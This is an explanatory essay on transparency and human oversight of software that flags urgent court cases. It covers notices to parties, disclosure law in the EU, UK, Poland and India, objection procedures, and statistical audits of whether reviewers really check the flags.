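People in other cases also lose a little time, but individual notices would not help them. About 3,000 cases are waiting at the invented court at any moment, and the reviewer confirms about four flags a day. Notifying everyone whom a flagged case overtakes would take about 12,000 messages a day, nearly all of them about a delay of a few minutes. It is more useful to tell everyone at filing that ordinary cases wait about two days longer because urgent ones go first, and to keep that figure up to date in the register. Anyone who loses a scheduled hearing date should get an individual notice.

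Two groups who may have the most to lose don't get the notice of a move. The first is people whose urgency flags a reviewer wrongly rejects. The case stays where it was, so the tenant never learns that anyone considered moving it. The court should tell her that the flag was rejected and why. The second is people whose urgent cases the software missed. The court can't identify them, so the general notice has to prompt them to come forward.

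### Sample texts for the urgency flag

The invented court's register entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and purpose | Urgency flag: finds cases that may need an early hearing |
| Reasons for a flag | Loss of a home; risk to a child; threat of violence; illness, or loss of water, heating or power; another loss with a date; several weaker signs together |
| Information used | Dates of threatened harm, medical letters, other signs of danger in the documents, the type of case, and whether the party has a lawyer |
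| Information not used | Ethnicity, religion, nationality, a party's earlier cases, or which lawyer or judge is involved; we test this after every update |
| What it can change | The hearing date: usually 5 days away instead of about 47 |
| What it can't change | Any legal deadline, or the law that the judge applies |
| Who confirms it | A registrar, within one working day; only a judge, or a registrar with the legal power to decide, can reject a flag in an eviction or child protection case |
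| Errors last year | 6 in 10 flagged cases were not urgent; the software missed 1 in 5 urgent cases |
| Effect on other cases | They wait about 2 days longer |
| Software | Version 3.2, with the supplier's name and the date of the last test |
| Questions and objections | By phone, text or email, or at the counter |

The general notice has to be shorter because people receive it with many other papers:

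> We use software to look for cases that may need an early hearing. A member of staff checks each one before we move it. The software misses some urgent cases. Most people wait about seven weeks for a hearing. If you could lose your home or come to harm before then, please tell us now, even if you have already written it in your papers.

The tenant whose eviction is nine days away then receives a notice about her own case:

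> We have moved your hearing to Monday at 10 am. Our software suggested an early hearing because your eviction notice (page 1) gives a date before your hearing would normally take place. A registrar read the notice and agreed. The court has not decided who is right. If any of this is wrong, or you cannot be ready by Monday, contact us by 4 pm on Thursday and give the number 1187. A different person will look at your case and reply by 4 pm on Friday.

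She gets the reason in words because "F1" and "A6" would mean nothing to her. The court should write one standard sentence for each code, so that the notice always matches the log. It should also translate these sentences in advance into the languages its users most often need.

The landlord's notice has the same date, deadline and reference number, but it gives the reason differently:

> We hold a hearing early when someone may lose their home, come to harm or suffer another serious loss before the usual date. You can ask us for the reason in this case.

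### What a court can withhold

The landlord's notice omits the specific reason for the flag in order to protect people in other cases. Suppose a woman tells the court that the defendant, her former partner, has threatened her. If his notice gave "threat of violence" as the reason, he would learn that she had reported him. If the court omitted the reason only in dangerous cases, he could infer this from the missing reason. Every opposing party therefore gets the same general wording, and staff check for danger before they answer a request for more detail.

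The drawback is that the landlord has to ask for a detail the court could safely have given him at once. In most cases staff can tell him the same day. If they see a risk, a judge hears from the person at risk and then decides what he can be told. The court can leave the detail out of a notice about a date and still allow it at trial, where the landlord may need to answer the allegation. The judge in the case is responsible for managing that.

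Sealed material, which only certain people may read, needs similar care because a flag can cite it. If a report in a sealed child protection file led to an urgency flag, the court can tell a party without access that the reason is a document she can't see. If she objects, a judge who can read the report should check the flag. The register can also reveal private information when its counts are small. If it showed a single flag for violence in a small town in March, neighbours might guess whose it was, so the court should publish yearly totals and combine categories that have only a few cases.

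Courts have a weaker case for keeping thresholds secret. Parties might change their words to get a flag. If the invented court published its points, a claimant with an ordinary debt case and no lawyer could work out that a date of harm and a medical letter would take her from 10 points to 60, above the threshold of 55. But the court wants tenants to know that eviction dates count, so that more of them attach their eviction notices. It can publish the kinds of fact that count and withhold the points, the threshold and any wording that the software treats as a sign of urgency.

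Even this secrecy protects the court poorly from the people most able to exploit the software. A firm that files 500 housing claims a year can learn a lot from which ones get early hearings, while a tenant with one case can't. A reviewer who checks the eviction notice is a better defence than secrecy. The court can also publish the points for versions of the software it no longer uses.

A supplier may claim that its method is a trade secret. That can justify withholding the code or the exact weights, but a court should still be able to explain its own hearing dates. The contract should allow it to tell parties the reason for a flag and how changing a fact would affect it.

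Whenever the court withholds something, the log should show what it withheld, on what ground, and who decided. An auditor should be able to see the full version. Otherwise, staff could cite "safety" to avoid explaining a mistake.

### Whether categories are enough

Critics of category-level disclosure argue that it gives too little detail to support a challenge. The invented court's points score supports their argument. A tenant with no medical letter who faces eviction in nine days scores 60 points and gets a flag if she has no lawyer. If she has a lawyer, she scores 50 and gets no flag, although she is just as likely to lose her home. The register correctly lists dates, medical letters, the type of case and whether the party has a lawyer as the software's inputs, but nobody could find this flaw from that list.

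The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading European ruling on how much people can ask to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given some of her social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that any further detail was a trade secret.

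An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the decision, but the council declined because it thought the agency had done what it had to, although she had received nothing new. She went back to court, where the judge noticed that her credit was very good according to the information the agency had given her, even though its actual assessment had led to the refusal. "Equal weight" was too vague for her to tell what had gone wrong, or even whether the explanation applied to the score that had counted against her.

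An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed much more. The expert recommended giving her the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list scores produced by the same method over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, even if the system is complicated. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would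 have changed the result.

That suggestion is the best reply to the critics. A tenant with a lawyer could ask why the software didn't flag her case. The court could rerun the score, changing one fact at a time, and tell her that the software would have flagged the case if she had no lawyer. She and the reviewer would both see that this makes no sense, even without knowing the weights. The court should change only facts that appear in the case, since someone who could request hundreds of variations could eventually work out the weights.

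The critics are right that categories give too little detail to someone who wants to challenge a decision, who needs an explanation of her own case. Categories are still useful to people who have not yet filed, and to journalists and others who want to know what kind of software the court runs. The tenant also has to know that she can ask for the fuller explanation, so it must be open to people who never received a flag.

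The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not, as a general rule, exclude access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A listing office that wants to keep its supplier's secrets from a party could likewise show them to a judge who has no part in listing.

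The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not strictly apply to a flag that a registrar had properly examined. It might apply if she accepted flags without looking at them, given what the same court decided about SCHUFA's scores. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the SCHUFA judgment had left open how much the person could ask to know. A court can explain a hearing date without first settling whether its registrar's review is thorough enough.

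### Duties in India, Europe and the UK

Existing rules tend to cover one or two of the four layers. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard provides a register, where government departments publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section on the tool's data and risks, how people review its output, and how the public can appeal. A court could use these headings for its own register.

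The courts service in England and Wales is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, so the standard should cover its tools, but the judiciary is not a government department. Each record describes a tool in general terms, and nobody has to tell a party that the tool affected her case. Departments were also slow to comply. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be mandatory for them, but The Guardian reported in November 2024 that none had registered a tool since the announcement. Dozens of records have appeared since that report.

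The Polish government kept even the general rules of a court algorithm secret, which led to a dispute that lasted about three years. Since 2018 a computer system has assigned cases to Polish judges at random, partly to stop court presidents from choosing who hears a case. Campaigners asked to see the algorithm, but the Ministry of Justice refused, saying it was technical material rather than public information. In April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court decided that the algorithm was public information. The ministry released a description of it later that year but not the source code, so outsiders still couldn't run the program to confirm that it was fair.

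The ministry had little reason to fear that people would game the draw, because knowing the rules of a fair draw doesn't help anyone predict the result. Its secrecy mainly reduced trust in a system meant to show that nobody was choosing the judges. An urgency flag is easier to exploit than a draw, so a court has more reason to withhold its thresholds, but the Polish ruling suggests that it can't treat the whole method as an internal matter.

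Under Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it. A general notice at filing might be enough, because the Act doesn't specify what else they must be told. The duty covers only individuals, so a small firm that is party to a case would have no right to be told.

Article 86 comes closer to the explanation on request. It lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this one applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so it could cover a flag that a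 registrar had confirmed or rejected. A tenant refused an early hearing would have a good claim, but someone who waited two days longer would not.

Both articles apply only if the flag comes from a high-risk system, which is uncertain for urgency flags. Article 26(11) is among the duties postponed to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help anyone sooner.

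The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations come closest to requiring a notice in the individual case. Regulation 43 would require a court to tell the parties, in a timely and accessible way, when an AI tool materially assists in managing their case and may affect how it proceeds. The duty covers all permitted uses, including scheduling hearings and ranking pending cases. An urgency flag that moves a hearing should therefore lead to a notice.

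The Indian Express takes "materially" to mean that litigants will not learn of every use of AI in their cases. A court might decide that a flag the reviewer rejected gave no material assistance because it changed nothing, and the tenant would then not be told about the decision that hurt her. But regulation 43(3) also requires courts to declare any use of AI that they initiate in any court process, whether or not it was material, which seems to cover the rejected flag.

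The declaration is supposed to follow a form in Annexure II, but the Supreme Court published the draft without that annexure, as a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University complained. Mishra, Narain and colleagues asked the court in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* to publish the missing annexures and allow another round of comments. The National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) also calls for the final version to include them. Without the form, it is unclear whether a party would learn the reason for a flag or only that the court used AI. Regulation 43(3) also doesn't specify who receives the declaration.

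Mishra and colleagues suggest that when a judge consults AI, the parties should learn that she did, what kind of output she received and whether she followed it. They also argue that she shouldn't have to give reasons just because she departed from the output, since a judgment has to be justified by its own legal reasoning. That is a good argument about judgments, but it applies less well to a case's place in the queue. A rejected flag usually has no other reasoning behind it, so without an action reason the tenant would have nothing to respond to.

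The draft is weaker on the public register. Each court must keep one, but can limit what it puts online on grounds of data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. A cautious court could use these grounds to publish little more than a list of products. Regulation 20 partly offsets this by banning any undisclosed or unexplainable system that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. If a supplier refused to let the court explain an urgency flag, the court might not be able to use the flag at all.

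National Law University, Jodhpur proposes full explanations for systems that affect liberty or the outcome of a case, but mostly documentation and evidence of reliability for administrative tools, such as those that screen electronic filings. This would save effort on trivial flags. However, a screening tool can cause a party to miss a deadline, so the harm a flag can do is a better guide to how much to tell the party than the type of tool.

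### The objection procedure

A notice is useful only if the court has a way to deal with the answer. The invented court adds five paragraphs to its model clause:

> (6) A party may object to a flag, or to the rejection of a flag, in writing or by speaking to staff, without paying a fee. (7) A party has one working day to object if the hearing is within a week, and 14 days otherwise, but may object to the rejection of an urgency flag at any time before the hearing. The court decides each objection within one working day, or sooner if serious harm could occur before then. (8) Someone who took no part in the first decision decides the objection. If the objection depends on a disputed fact, a judge decides it. (9) If the objection succeeds, the court gives the case the place it would have had without the mistake, or the next suitable hearing if that date has passed. (10) The court records the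 objection, the outcome and the reason, and tells every party affected by the outcome.

The request in paragraph 6 should be as simple as possible. A tenant need only write "The landlord has cancelled the eviction", and staff can find the right page and code. A form that asked the tenant to identify the software's error would exclude most people without lawyers. The court can limit each party to one objection per flag unless that party has new information.

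The deadlines are short because delay can make a successful objection useless. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects the tenant's flag on a Wednesday, nine days before her eviction. If the court texts her that day, she can object on Thursday and get a decision on Friday. A hearing five days later would be on the following Wednesday, two days before the eviction. If the court posts a letter instead, it may not arrive until Friday. If she then objects on Monday and the court decides on Tuesday, five days later is a Sunday, so the earliest hearing is on Monday, three days after the eviction.

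The court shouldn't postpone an early hearing while it considers an objection. Otherwise a landlord could object just to push the hearing past the eviction date. If he objects on Thursday and the court agrees with him on Friday, it can cancel Monday's hearing and give the slot to another urgent case.

Whoever decides the objection should read the file and the objection before seeing the first reviewer's reason. In a small court with only one registrar, a judge or a registrar from another court can decide it. The extra work should be manageable. A careful reviewer at the invented court rejects about 1,440 flags a year. If one in ten of those decisions led to an objection and each objection took 15 minutes, the total would be 36 hours a year, compared with 240 for the original reviews.

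A court restores a case's place in the queue by using its original filing date. Suppose a flag wrongly sends a case to a longer track, and an objection succeeds 30 days after filing. If the normal wait is about 47 days, the case should be heard about 17 days later. If the court put it at the back of the queue, the hearing would be on about day 77, a delay of 30 days. Restoring its place is fair to the people behind it, because it would have been ahead of them anyway.

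People can't object to a flag in someone else's case, because they have no right to read the file. Someone who lost a fixed date because of the flag can object to the loss based on her own circumstances, for example that her only witness is about to leave the country. Anyone else can ask for an early hearing in her own case.

The log should link each objection to the flag's number and record the ground of the objection, the name of the person who decided it, the new action reason, and the case's place before and after. The party should receive the outcome in plain words. The register can include the number of objections of each kind and how many succeeded, so that people considering an objection can judge whether it is worth the trouble.

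India's draft would give parties a much narrower remedy. Under regulation 52(1), a party can apply to the court that used the AI system if she suffers harm from a use that regulation 20 prohibits, such as scoring a person's risk of absconding. The draft permits scheduling and prioritising cases, so a tenant whose urgency flag was wrongly rejected usually couldn't use this remedy. It is also worded for harm already suffered, whereas she needs a decision before the eviction.

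National Law University, Jodhpur recommends extending the remedy to harm from a breach of any of the regulations. That would help if, for example, the court failed to send her a notice. It wouldn't cover an ordinary mistake, because an officer can follow every regulation and still misread a date. The university also wants a higher court to hear these grievances, since otherwise the court that used the software would be judging its own conduct. This is a sound objection to giving the same court the final decision, but a higher court is unlikely to decide within a day. A different reviewer can deal with the hearing date first, and a higher court can hear any complaint that remains.

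Regulation 52(2) of the draft also lets each High Court set procedures for grievances about the use of AI in court processes, with forms that people with little legal knowledge can use. This power isn't limited to prohibited uses, so a High Court could adopt the five paragraphs above without any change to the draft, but it doesn't have to use the power. Regulation 53 preserves remedies under other laws, but a separate lawsuit would rarely finish before an eviction. Business Standard reported that former Chief Justice Chandrachud asked for a way for litigants to challenge AI-related errors, including mistranslations, to be added before the court finalises the regulations.

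## Checking that confirmation is a real check

A reviewer can accept everything the software suggests and still leave a perfect log. To find out whether she catches mistakes, the court has to compare her decisions with evidence that comes from neither her nor the software.

### The confirmation rate

The quickest test uses the confirmation rate, which is the share of flags that the reviewer accepts or changes. At the invented court, 40% of urgency flags are true. Suppose a good reviewer confirms 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Her confirmation rate should then be about:

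(0.4 × 95%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 44%

The software raises 200 flags in four weeks, so she would confirm about 88. The number of true flags varies from month to month, but her total would be between 74 and 102 about 95% of the time.

If the log shows 190 confirmations instead, a rate of 95%, she is almost certainly rubber-stamping. About 80 of the 200 flags are true, so even if she confirmed all of those, she also confirmed about 110 of the roughly 120 false ones. Chance variation in the number of true flags can't explain this, because even in an unusual month with 94 true flags, she would have confirmed at least 96 of the 106 false ones.

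A very low confirmation rate is also a warning sign. If she confirmed only 40 of the 200 flags, she rejected at least half of the true ones.

The court can draw these conclusions only because it knows the software's precision. The table shows what a 95% confirmation rate means at different levels of precision.

| Share of flags that are true | Smallest share of false flags she could have confirmed |
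|---|---|
| 40% | 92% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% |

If 95% of the flags are true, a perfect reviewer would confirm 95% of them, so a court that doesn't know the software's precision (the share of its flags that are true) can't tell from a high confirmation rate whether a reviewer is checking them. The court also can't work out precision from the reviewer's own decisions. If it counted every confirmed flag as true, a reviewer who confirmed 95% of flags without checking them would make the software look 95% precise, and her confirmation rate would then look ideal.

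A Dutch inspection shows how little an agreement rate can reveal. In 2025 the Netherlands' Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined OxRec, a tool that estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. Probation staff must use it when they advise prosecutors and judges. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who weren't in prison, and given drug problems the wrong weight, since its launch in 2018. The inspectors recalculated the scores for every possible combination of answers and estimated that these and other faults put about 21% of results for general reoffending in the wrong risk category, usually one that was too low.

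Staff's own final judgments matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases and differed in the other 22%, which is about as often as the tool was wrong. Staff may have caught nearly every mistake, or they may have disagreed mainly when the tool was right. We can't tell which from these two rates, because they don't show how many of the disagreements were in cases the tool got wrong.

The first explanation is hard to believe, since the faults went unnoticed for years. A training podcast had also told staff that their judgment without OxRec was no more reliable than tossing a coin, and the software showed them its result just before they entered their own. The inspectors interviewed only five staff. Some said OxRec could decide a doubtful case, while others said they still had to justify their whole assessment and could depart from the tool.

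### Blind second review

To measure precision independently, the court can ask a second person to read a random sample of files without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. At the invented court, a registrar from another court does this each quarter. He reads 100 flagged files and 75 unflagged ones in mixed order, and decides whether each case needs an early hearing. He sees each file as it stood when the first reviewer made her decision, so that she isn't unfairly judged by a letter that arrived later. At six minutes a file, this takes 17.5 hours.

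If he finds that 40 of the 100 flagged cases are urgent, the true precision is probably between 31% and 50%. After a year and 400 flagged cases, the range narrows to about 35% to 45%.

His decisions also show which flags the first reviewer got wrong. The table compares three possible reviewers on the same 100 flags.

| | True flags confirmed, out of 40 | False flags confirmed, out of 60 | Confirmation rate |
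|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 38 | 6 | 44% |
| Reviewer who picks at random | 18 | 26 | 44% |
| Rubber-stamping reviewer | 39 | 56 | 95% |

The court can identify the third reviewer from the confirmation rate, but can't use it to tell the first two apart. A reviewer who learned that managers expected 44% could reach that rate by rejecting flags without reading them, so the court shouldn't make the expected rate a target.

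The second reader will also make mistakes. If that reader gets one case in ten wrong, even a perfect first reviewer will seem to reject one true flag in seven. A judge should therefore settle the cases where the two disagree, and also look at a few where they agree, since both may have missed the same letter.

If a court with little time checks only the flags that the reviewer rejected, it can discourage good rejections. A participant raised a similar concern in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of public algorithm registers. Caseworkers in the study may have to write a report when they depart from the recommendation of a tool called Avola, and quality assurance staff check whether the departure was justified. The participant worried that this, along with time pressure, might stop caseworkers from disagreeing with the tool. The study doesn't measure whether it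 does. Checking a random sample of confirmed and rejected flags avoids the problem because reviewers can't escape a check by agreeing with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for the same reason.

The blind review is more useful if the software has saved the answers the reviewer gave before she saw the flags. Suppose she changed 12 of her 100 answers after seeing the flags, each time towards what the flag suggested. If the second reader agrees with ten of the changes, the flags helped her notice facts she had missed, but if he agrees with only two, the flags are leading her to abandon good first judgments.

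### Test cases with known answers

Blind review is slow because the court has to wait for errors to occur. The court can get a faster answer by planting errors in a training copy of the system, which has the same screen but no connection to real hearings. Staff take old files, change the names and add the kinds of mistakes the software makes. For instance, they attach a letter in which the landlord withdraws the eviction notice, or a notice addressed to a different tenant.

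The hypothetical court gives its reviewer 50 false flags and 33 true ones over a quarter, or about seven a week. This is about the usual mix. Without the true flags, a reviewer who rejected every flag would get a perfect score.

Suppose she accepts 20 of the 50 false flags, or 40%. With only 50 cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54% (the 95% confidence interval). Even 28% is almost three times the 10% that the court expects, so the court doesn't need more cases to know that something is wrong. If she had accepted eight, the range would be about 8% to 29%. She might then be doing as well as expected or much worse, and the court should test her further before drawing a conclusion.

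The kinds of mistakes she misses matter as well as the number. If 15 of the 20 involved a threat that had ended, the screen may be hiding later letters, and a new reviewer would probably do no better.

People tend to take more care when they know they are being tested, so these results show the reviewer at her best. Failing is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a reviewer who passes may still check real flags less carefully. The court shouldn't try to test her secretly by planting fake cases in the live queue, because a fake case could take a hearing from someone who needs it.

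*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends using known errors in training. It describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated advice they wouldn't have given themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. A reviewer who has already caught the software making an obvious mistake may be quicker to look for others.

### Review times and repeated reasons

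The court can use the log to spot weak reviews between tests. If a reviewer confirms a flag 20 seconds after opening it, when the invented court expects reviews to average six minutes, she can't have read much of the file. The test cases can help the court set a realistic minimum review time by showing how long reviewers take on the flags they judge correctly.

A long review is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the file open while she was away. Comparing busy days with quiet ones is more informative. If she confirms 44% of flags on a normal day but 75% when 15 or more arrive, she is probably running out of time and confirming the remaining flags without checking them.

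The court should also look at how often she uses each action reason. Suppose 80 of her 88 confirmations in a month are coded A6, which means a dated harm will come before the ordinary hearing. This may be fine if most of the flags concern evictions, but it would be suspicious if she also used A6 for most F6 flags, for which the software found no single reason. Someone can then open the cited page for 20 of the A6 entries and check whether it contains a date. Comparing her with her deputy also helps, as long as the flags are divided between them at random. If she uses A6 for 90% of her confirmations and he uses it for 55%, one of them may be choosing it out of habit.

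### Urgent cases that the software missed

None of these tests can find an urgent case that the software never flagged. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tested how an AI system's settings affect what it sends for human review, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The experiment covered one task and one model and observed no reviewers, but the point clearly applies to the 21,600 cases a year that the invented court's software doesn't flag.

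The second reader checks 75 unflagged files a quarter, or 300 a year. Even if he finds no urgent cases among them, the software might still miss quite a few. When a sample contains no urgent cases, three divided by the sample size gives roughly the highest plausible rate of them. Here that is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, which would mean 216 missed cases a year. With 960 urgent cases flagged, recall could then be anywhere between 82% and 100%.

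The software actually misses 240 cases, so he would more likely find about three. Finding three in 300 is consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 45 to 630 missed cases a year. A sample of this size can therefore reveal very poor performance but not a gradual decline.

The court can learn more from the same number of files by reading more of those that scored just below the threshold. Under the figures given earlier for lower thresholds, the 2,400 cases closest to being flagged include 120 urgent ones, or one in 20. Among the other 19,200, only one in 160 is urgent. If the second reader takes 150 files from each group, he should find about seven or eight urgent cases in the first and one in the second. To estimate the total number of urgent cases missed, the court must multiply each group's rate by the size of that group and add the results. Calculating a single rate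 from the combined samples would make the software look much worse than it is.

Courts discover some missed cases without sampling. Staff raise flags by hand, parties ask for early hearings, and judges find at the hearing that the harm has already happened. Courts can't calculate a miss rate from these cases, because the people least able to complain are the least likely to appear among them. But the cases can show the supplier which problem to investigate first, for example if five in a row involve a loss of water.

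### Comparing groups of parties

An acceptable average can hide unequal treatment. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a recruitment service run for Barcelona's city council, where analysts search a commercial platform and choose candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted 0.79 times as often as men. American practice treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this threshold isn't a legal test in Europe.

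The audit couldn't establish what caused the gap. The data didn't include candidates' qualifications, and nobody recorded why the analysts chose or rejected candidates or whom the platform left out of its search results. The overall gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 over the five years, so an audit of only the first or last year would have given a misleading picture of the other.

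A court should compare at least four figures for each group: the share of flags that are false, the share of urgent cases the software misses, the share of true flags the reviewer rejects, and the time from filing to hearing in urgent cases. A group can do worse than another on one of the first three figures and better on the next. The invented court's software gives extra points to people without lawyers, so it misses more urgent cases from people with lawyers. The reviewer may then reject more true flags from people without lawyers, because their papers are harder to follow. If the court compared only average waiting times, the two errors could cancel out.

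Waiting time needs its own comparison because a party can face a delay even if no one misjudges her case. If a tenant's letter must be translated before the software can process it, her flag may arrive a week late. The court would miss this delay if it measured waiting time from the flag instead of the filing.

Small numbers make these comparisons difficult. Suppose the second reader finds 160 true flags in a year's sample. In 140 of them the party used the court's main language, and the reviewer had wrongly rejected seven, or 5%. In the other 20 the party used another language, and the reviewer had wrongly rejected three, or 15%. The second rate is three times the first, but with only 20 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

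The court shouldn't dismiss the result for that reason. It can start by reading the three files, which may show an obvious shared cause, such as a poor translation. The second reader can then read all the flagged cases from that group instead of a sample. At the invented court that would be about 300 files and 30 hours' work, and about 120 of the flags would be true. If the reviewer had rejected 18 of those, the rate would still be 15%, but the range would be about 10% to 22%, and chance would no longer be a good explanation.

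The choice of measure can also hide a gap. The reviewer accepts 85% of true flags from the smaller group and 95% from the larger one, a ratio of 0.89, which passes the 0.80 benchmark. But the reviewer rejects 15% of urgent cases from the smaller group and 5% from the larger one, a threefold difference. For urgency flags, the court should compare rejection rates, because wrongly rejecting urgent cases causes the harm. It should also expect some false alarms, since ten groups and four measures make 40 comparisons, and about two will look significant by chance at the 5% level.

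Human review can narrow such gaps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Without an algorithm, they investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for other children. When staff could see the algorithm's score, the gap was smaller than without it, and smaller than the researchers estimate it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. Review can also add a gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate overall, but had different effects on Black and white defendants who were rated high risk. The court therefore has to measure the software's errors and the reviewer's errors separately.

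### What tests on past cases can establish

A supplier will usually offer the court the results of a test on past cases before any reviewer has seen a flag. *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*, by Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026), describes a careful test of this kind. Their software ranks open cases in the intake unit of the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico, and each week lists the 300 most likely to leave the unit within six months.

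The researchers trained the model only on records that existed before each test date, so it could not score well by using information from the future. They then compared its list with what happened next. On average, 73.5% of the listed cases closed in time, or about 220 out of 300. A random list would have scored about 26%, and a list based on how often each type of crime had closed in the past did no better.

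These results are good evidence that the software can predict what the office will do, but not that the listed cases deserved attention first. A case counts as a success if it leaves the unit for any reason, including that prosecutors could do nothing more with it. The best single predictor was how often the case had recently moved between units. The model also uses each prosecutor's caseload and record of closing cases, so a victim's case might rank lower because of who is handling it.

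The same problem arises if a supplier trains and tests an urgency flag on clerks' past decisions, because high precision then means only that the software imitates the clerks. To test whether the flags are right, the court needs experienced people to judge a sample of past files afresh.

Results also may not transfer, even between units of the same office. When the researchers tried the method in the unit for cases with no known suspect, precision was much lower and the method did only modestly better than the simple list.

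The software's second use is to find neglected cases. Of the 1,000 lowest-ranked cases each week, the researchers estimate that about 110, 319 or 652 have passed the time limit for prosecution. The estimate depends on which version of each offence they assume, because the database doesn't record the exact one. It is also unclear how much the ranking helps, because the paper gives two figures for a random list, 230 such cases in one place and 51 in another.

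Once prosecutors start working from the lists, repeating the test on past records will become less reliable. A case may close because it was on the list, which would make the model's predictions look better than they are. Sobrino and colleagues therefore plan a randomised trial. Each week for six weeks, they will take the 600 highest-ranked cases and mark a random half for priority. They will compare the two halves after six months. No results are available yet.

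The trial should show whether priority gets cases closed sooner. But prosecutors who spend more time on the prioritized half may have less for the other half, so comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit. A court running a similar trial would need to track waiting times in the rest of the queue and have blind second readers check whether the right cases got priority.

### The audit routine

The court should decide who runs each check, and what result leads to action, before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The invented court uses this routine for its urgency flags:

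| When | What to check | Who does it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Confirmation rate, review times, overdue flags, and changes of date with no recorded source | An analyst who doesn't run the hearing lists | Fewer than 15 or more than 29 of 50 flags confirmed; more than one confirmation in ten made in under a minute; any overdue flag or unexplained change |
| Quarterly | Blind second review, test cases, action reasons and the pages they cite | A registrar from another court | The reviewer confirms more than a fifth of false flags or rejects more than a fifth of true ones |
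| Yearly | Missed urgent cases, differences between groups, waiting times, and whether the flag's level is still right | An outside auditor, with the group that sorted the flags | Eight or more urgent cases among 300 randomly chosen unflagged ones; a gap between groups that a full reading of the files confirms |

A good reviewer will fall outside the weekly range once or twice a year by chance, so the analyst should first look at a few files and calculate the rate for the last 200 flags. But if even one flag takes effect without confirmation, the software gate has failed.

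The routine works only if the court records what happened after each flag. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a 2026 report by the Netherlands' national audit office (the Algemene Rekenkamer), examined iTrechter, which Dutch police use to pick out suspicious vehicles from roadside camera data. Officers choose which alerts to follow up. The auditors found that the police manage most of the tool's risks well but don't track what the alerts lead to, so nobody could say how many alerts officers had acted on or how many of those were right.

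### Acting on the results

Retraining makes sense if the reviewer does badly on test cases despite having enough time. She should go through the flags she got wrong, then take a new set a month later. If she fails again, someone else should confirm the flags. If she passes the tests but does badly in the blind review, the more likely causes are workload and pressure from managers, which training won't fix. If several reviewers miss the same kind of error, the court should change the screen.

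Green proposes requiring an agency to publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and to get approval after a public review, before it uses the algorithm. A court could at least run the test cases before it turns the flags on.

The court should consider changing the threshold when precision or recall is the problem. If only 22 of 100 flagged cases in the blind review are urgent, the true precision is probably between 15% and 31%, well below the usual 40%. The court should first look for a cause, such as a software update or a new type of case. If it finds nothing it can fix, it can raise the threshold. If the yearly sample shows too many missed cases and the reviewer has time to spare, the court can lower the threshold instead. After either change, it must recalculate the expected confirmation rate. At twenty flags a day and a precision of 22.5%, a good reviewer would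 confirm about 29%, so a rate that stayed at 44% would suggest that the reviewer was not checking the flags properly.

Some findings justify suspending the flag at once:

- flags take effect without confirmation, and the court can't block this immediately
- the software has a fault that makes its results unreliable
- no competent reviewer is available
- urgent cases from one group are clearly more likely to be missed or rejected, and the court has no quick remedy.

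Suspending a tool can disrupt the work that relies on it, as the OxRec case shows. The inspectors advised the probation service to fix the faults as soon as possible or stop using the tool for a time, although the service had told them that stopping would seriously disrupt its work. The service has since announced that it will stop using OxRec for now, according to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan, vaak te laag in* (2026). Shutting off every urgency flag also delays urgent cases, so if the fault affects only flags for a loss of heating or water, the court should suspend those and leave the rest running.

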